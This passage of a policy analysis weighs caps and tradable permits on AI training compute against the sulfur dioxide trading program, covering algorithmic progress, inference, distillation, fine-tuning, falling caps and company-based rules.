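The two studies are compatible, because an idea can take little compute to find and still need a large model to show its full value. A cap could make such ideas harder to recognize, and how much harder depends on whether it covers experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A cap on those runs would leave the other 90 percent free for finding better methods. A cap on all research compute would slow progress more, but the regulator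 would have to track many small jobs.

A cap would also not directly limit progress from better data. Patel and Han found that improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that data quality may matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything useful.

A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress, but nothing in this evidence suggests that progress would stop. A regulator should expect a cap near the frontier to become at least twice as loose every year.

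### One large run or many small ones

A ton of sulfur dioxide does about the same harm whichever plant in an area emits it, but compute may be more dangerous when it all goes into one model. If five developers have permits for 2×10^27 FLOP each, and one of them buys the other four's permits, it can train a model with the whole national total of 10^28 FLOP, five times its original quota.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. Five times the compute would therefore add roughly 10 points. In September 2026, the leader, GPT-6 Astra, was only 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

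A slightly higher score could matter a great deal if it means a model can complete a dangerous task that smaller models fail. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this to self-driving cars, where people care how often a car crashes, not how close it came to avoiding a crash. Five models that can almost design a biological weapon may be less dangerous than one that can.

Spreading compute out has its own risks. If five developers each train a capable model, thieves have five targets, and one of the developers may be careless. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that dozens of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. But it would be a coincidence if five runs of 2×10^27 FLOP carried exactly the same risk as one run of 10^28, which is the assumption behind one-for-one permit trading.

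A ceiling on each training run would be the counterpart of the local air quality limits on power plants, and would stop a developer from using all those permits on one model. But it would be harder to administer than a national total. EPA can easily tell one boiler from another, whereas developers make new models by fine-tuning and combining old ones, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. The regulator would need a record of which earlier models each model was built from, and rules for how much of their training compute to count toward the new one.

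Better algorithms would also make the ceiling less restrictive. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years a ceiling of 2×10^27 FLOP would allow a model that would have taken 1.8×10^28 FLOP at the start, more than the whole national total in the example.

With a ceiling on the compute used to train any one model, permits would mainly determine how many large models each company could train. If the greatest danger comes from the single most capable model, the ceiling would provide most of the protection, and it would not require a market in permits.

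### Capability that a training cap misses

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when they use more inference compute to reason for longer. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and math. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

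Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports substantial gains from larger inference budgets on some benchmarks and much smaller gains on others.

Developers already choose between these routes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A cap on training would give developers another reason to spend on inference, which would need no permits. Phase I similarly gave plant owners a reason to use units outside the market.

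Bringing inference under the cap would be difficult. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A regulator could still watch for very heavy inference, because that requires a large data center. Aguirre's speed limit for running a model works this way, but it would not stop someone from using a dangerous model at a modest speed.

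Inference can also speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI agents doing this work find better training methods, compute outside the cap will loosen it.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, reduces the compute developers need for training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train. If the cap covered every large model, distillation would let dangerous abilities spread with less compute but would not raise the highest level of capability. Developers could still distill large models trained before the cap or in countries outside it. Even under Aguirre's rule, which counts the larger model's compute too, the regulator would have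 to find out which model a developer had copied.

Fine-tuning and other post-training used to take about 1 percent of a model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 percent. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3×10^25 FLOP. If a cap ignored fine-tuning below a cutoff like this, a developer could improve a model repeatedly without using any permits. Adding up all the compute, as the EU does, closes this gap but requires the regulator to track a model for as long as its developer keeps improving it.

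### A cap that falls every year

Lowering the cap each year would offset better algorithms and keep the simplest feature of the sulfur program, a fixed number of permits that each cover the same amount. Congress could write the schedule into law so that the regulator would not be stuck with an outdated cap, as EPA was.

The rate is hard to choose. After three years, a cap that falls threefold a year will be 37 times too loose if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and almost three times too tight if they improve only 2.1-fold a year. The regulator could adjust the rate as evidence came in, but developers would then lobby over every adjustment and be less sure what their permits would be worth.

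The government would also have to prohibit banking. If capability per unit of compute triples each year, a permit saved for two years would allow nine times as much capability as when it was issued.

A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce. A cap that started at 10^27 FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year would reach about 4×10^24 after five years. About 1,300 H100s could do that much computation in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. With chips like those at Colossus 2, such a run would need only about 1 megawatt, which would be very hard to detect from outside. Barnett writes that if algorithms kept improving, a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

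He therefore thinks governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict some research too. They might have to keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. EPA did not have to restrict research to run the Acid Rain Program.

### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's multipliers, which would require more permits for riskier runs, could account for better algorithms and weak safeguards as well as compute. But evaluators would have to set each multiplier before anyone knew what the model could do, and developers would have good reason to contest every one. If permits cost $600 million per 10^27 FLOP, lowering the multiplier for a run of 2×10^27 FLOP from 1.5 to 0.5 would save its developer $1.2 billion.

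A formula based only on size would need less judgment:

permits needed = compute × (compute ÷ 10^27)

Five runs of 10^27 FLOP would need permits for 5×10^27 in total, while one run of 5×10^27 would need permits for 25×10^27. Developers could still trade permits, but building one very large model would be expensive. But the formula would not address better algorithms, and it would give developers a strong reason to declare one large run as several small ones.

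### Rules for capabilities or companies

A government could instead limit what models can do. This would avoid using compute as a proxy, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can yet define or measure dangerous abilities well enough. They also warn that if finding such an ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it.

The regulator could borrow the idea of substitute data and assume that a model has any dangerous ability its developer has not tested for, but it would still need tests that work. EPA had an agreed way to measure tons of sulfur dioxide and could leave the judgment about harm to Congress.

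Under the rules for companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, the law might cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whether it spends the money on training, inference or fine-tuning. The rules could also address risks that no compute count would reveal, such as poor protection against spies or secret use of a model inside the company.

It would be fairly easy to tell which companies the law covered. A developer might split itself into several firms to stay below $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat such firms as one. Judging whether a company's safety procedures were good enough would be much harder than subtracting tons of emissions from an account. EPA rarely had to make judgments of this kind, so it needed few staff. Rules for companies would also leave developers with nothing to trade, unless the government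 kept a compute cap as well.

Efficiency gains also weaken a spending threshold. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the compute cost of a given capability would fall from $1 billion to about $17 million in three years. The threshold would still cover the largest developers, but a growing number of smaller companies could build models that were once at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that regulating companies may not be enough if highly dangerous capabilities spread this way. In that case, they would also want heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.
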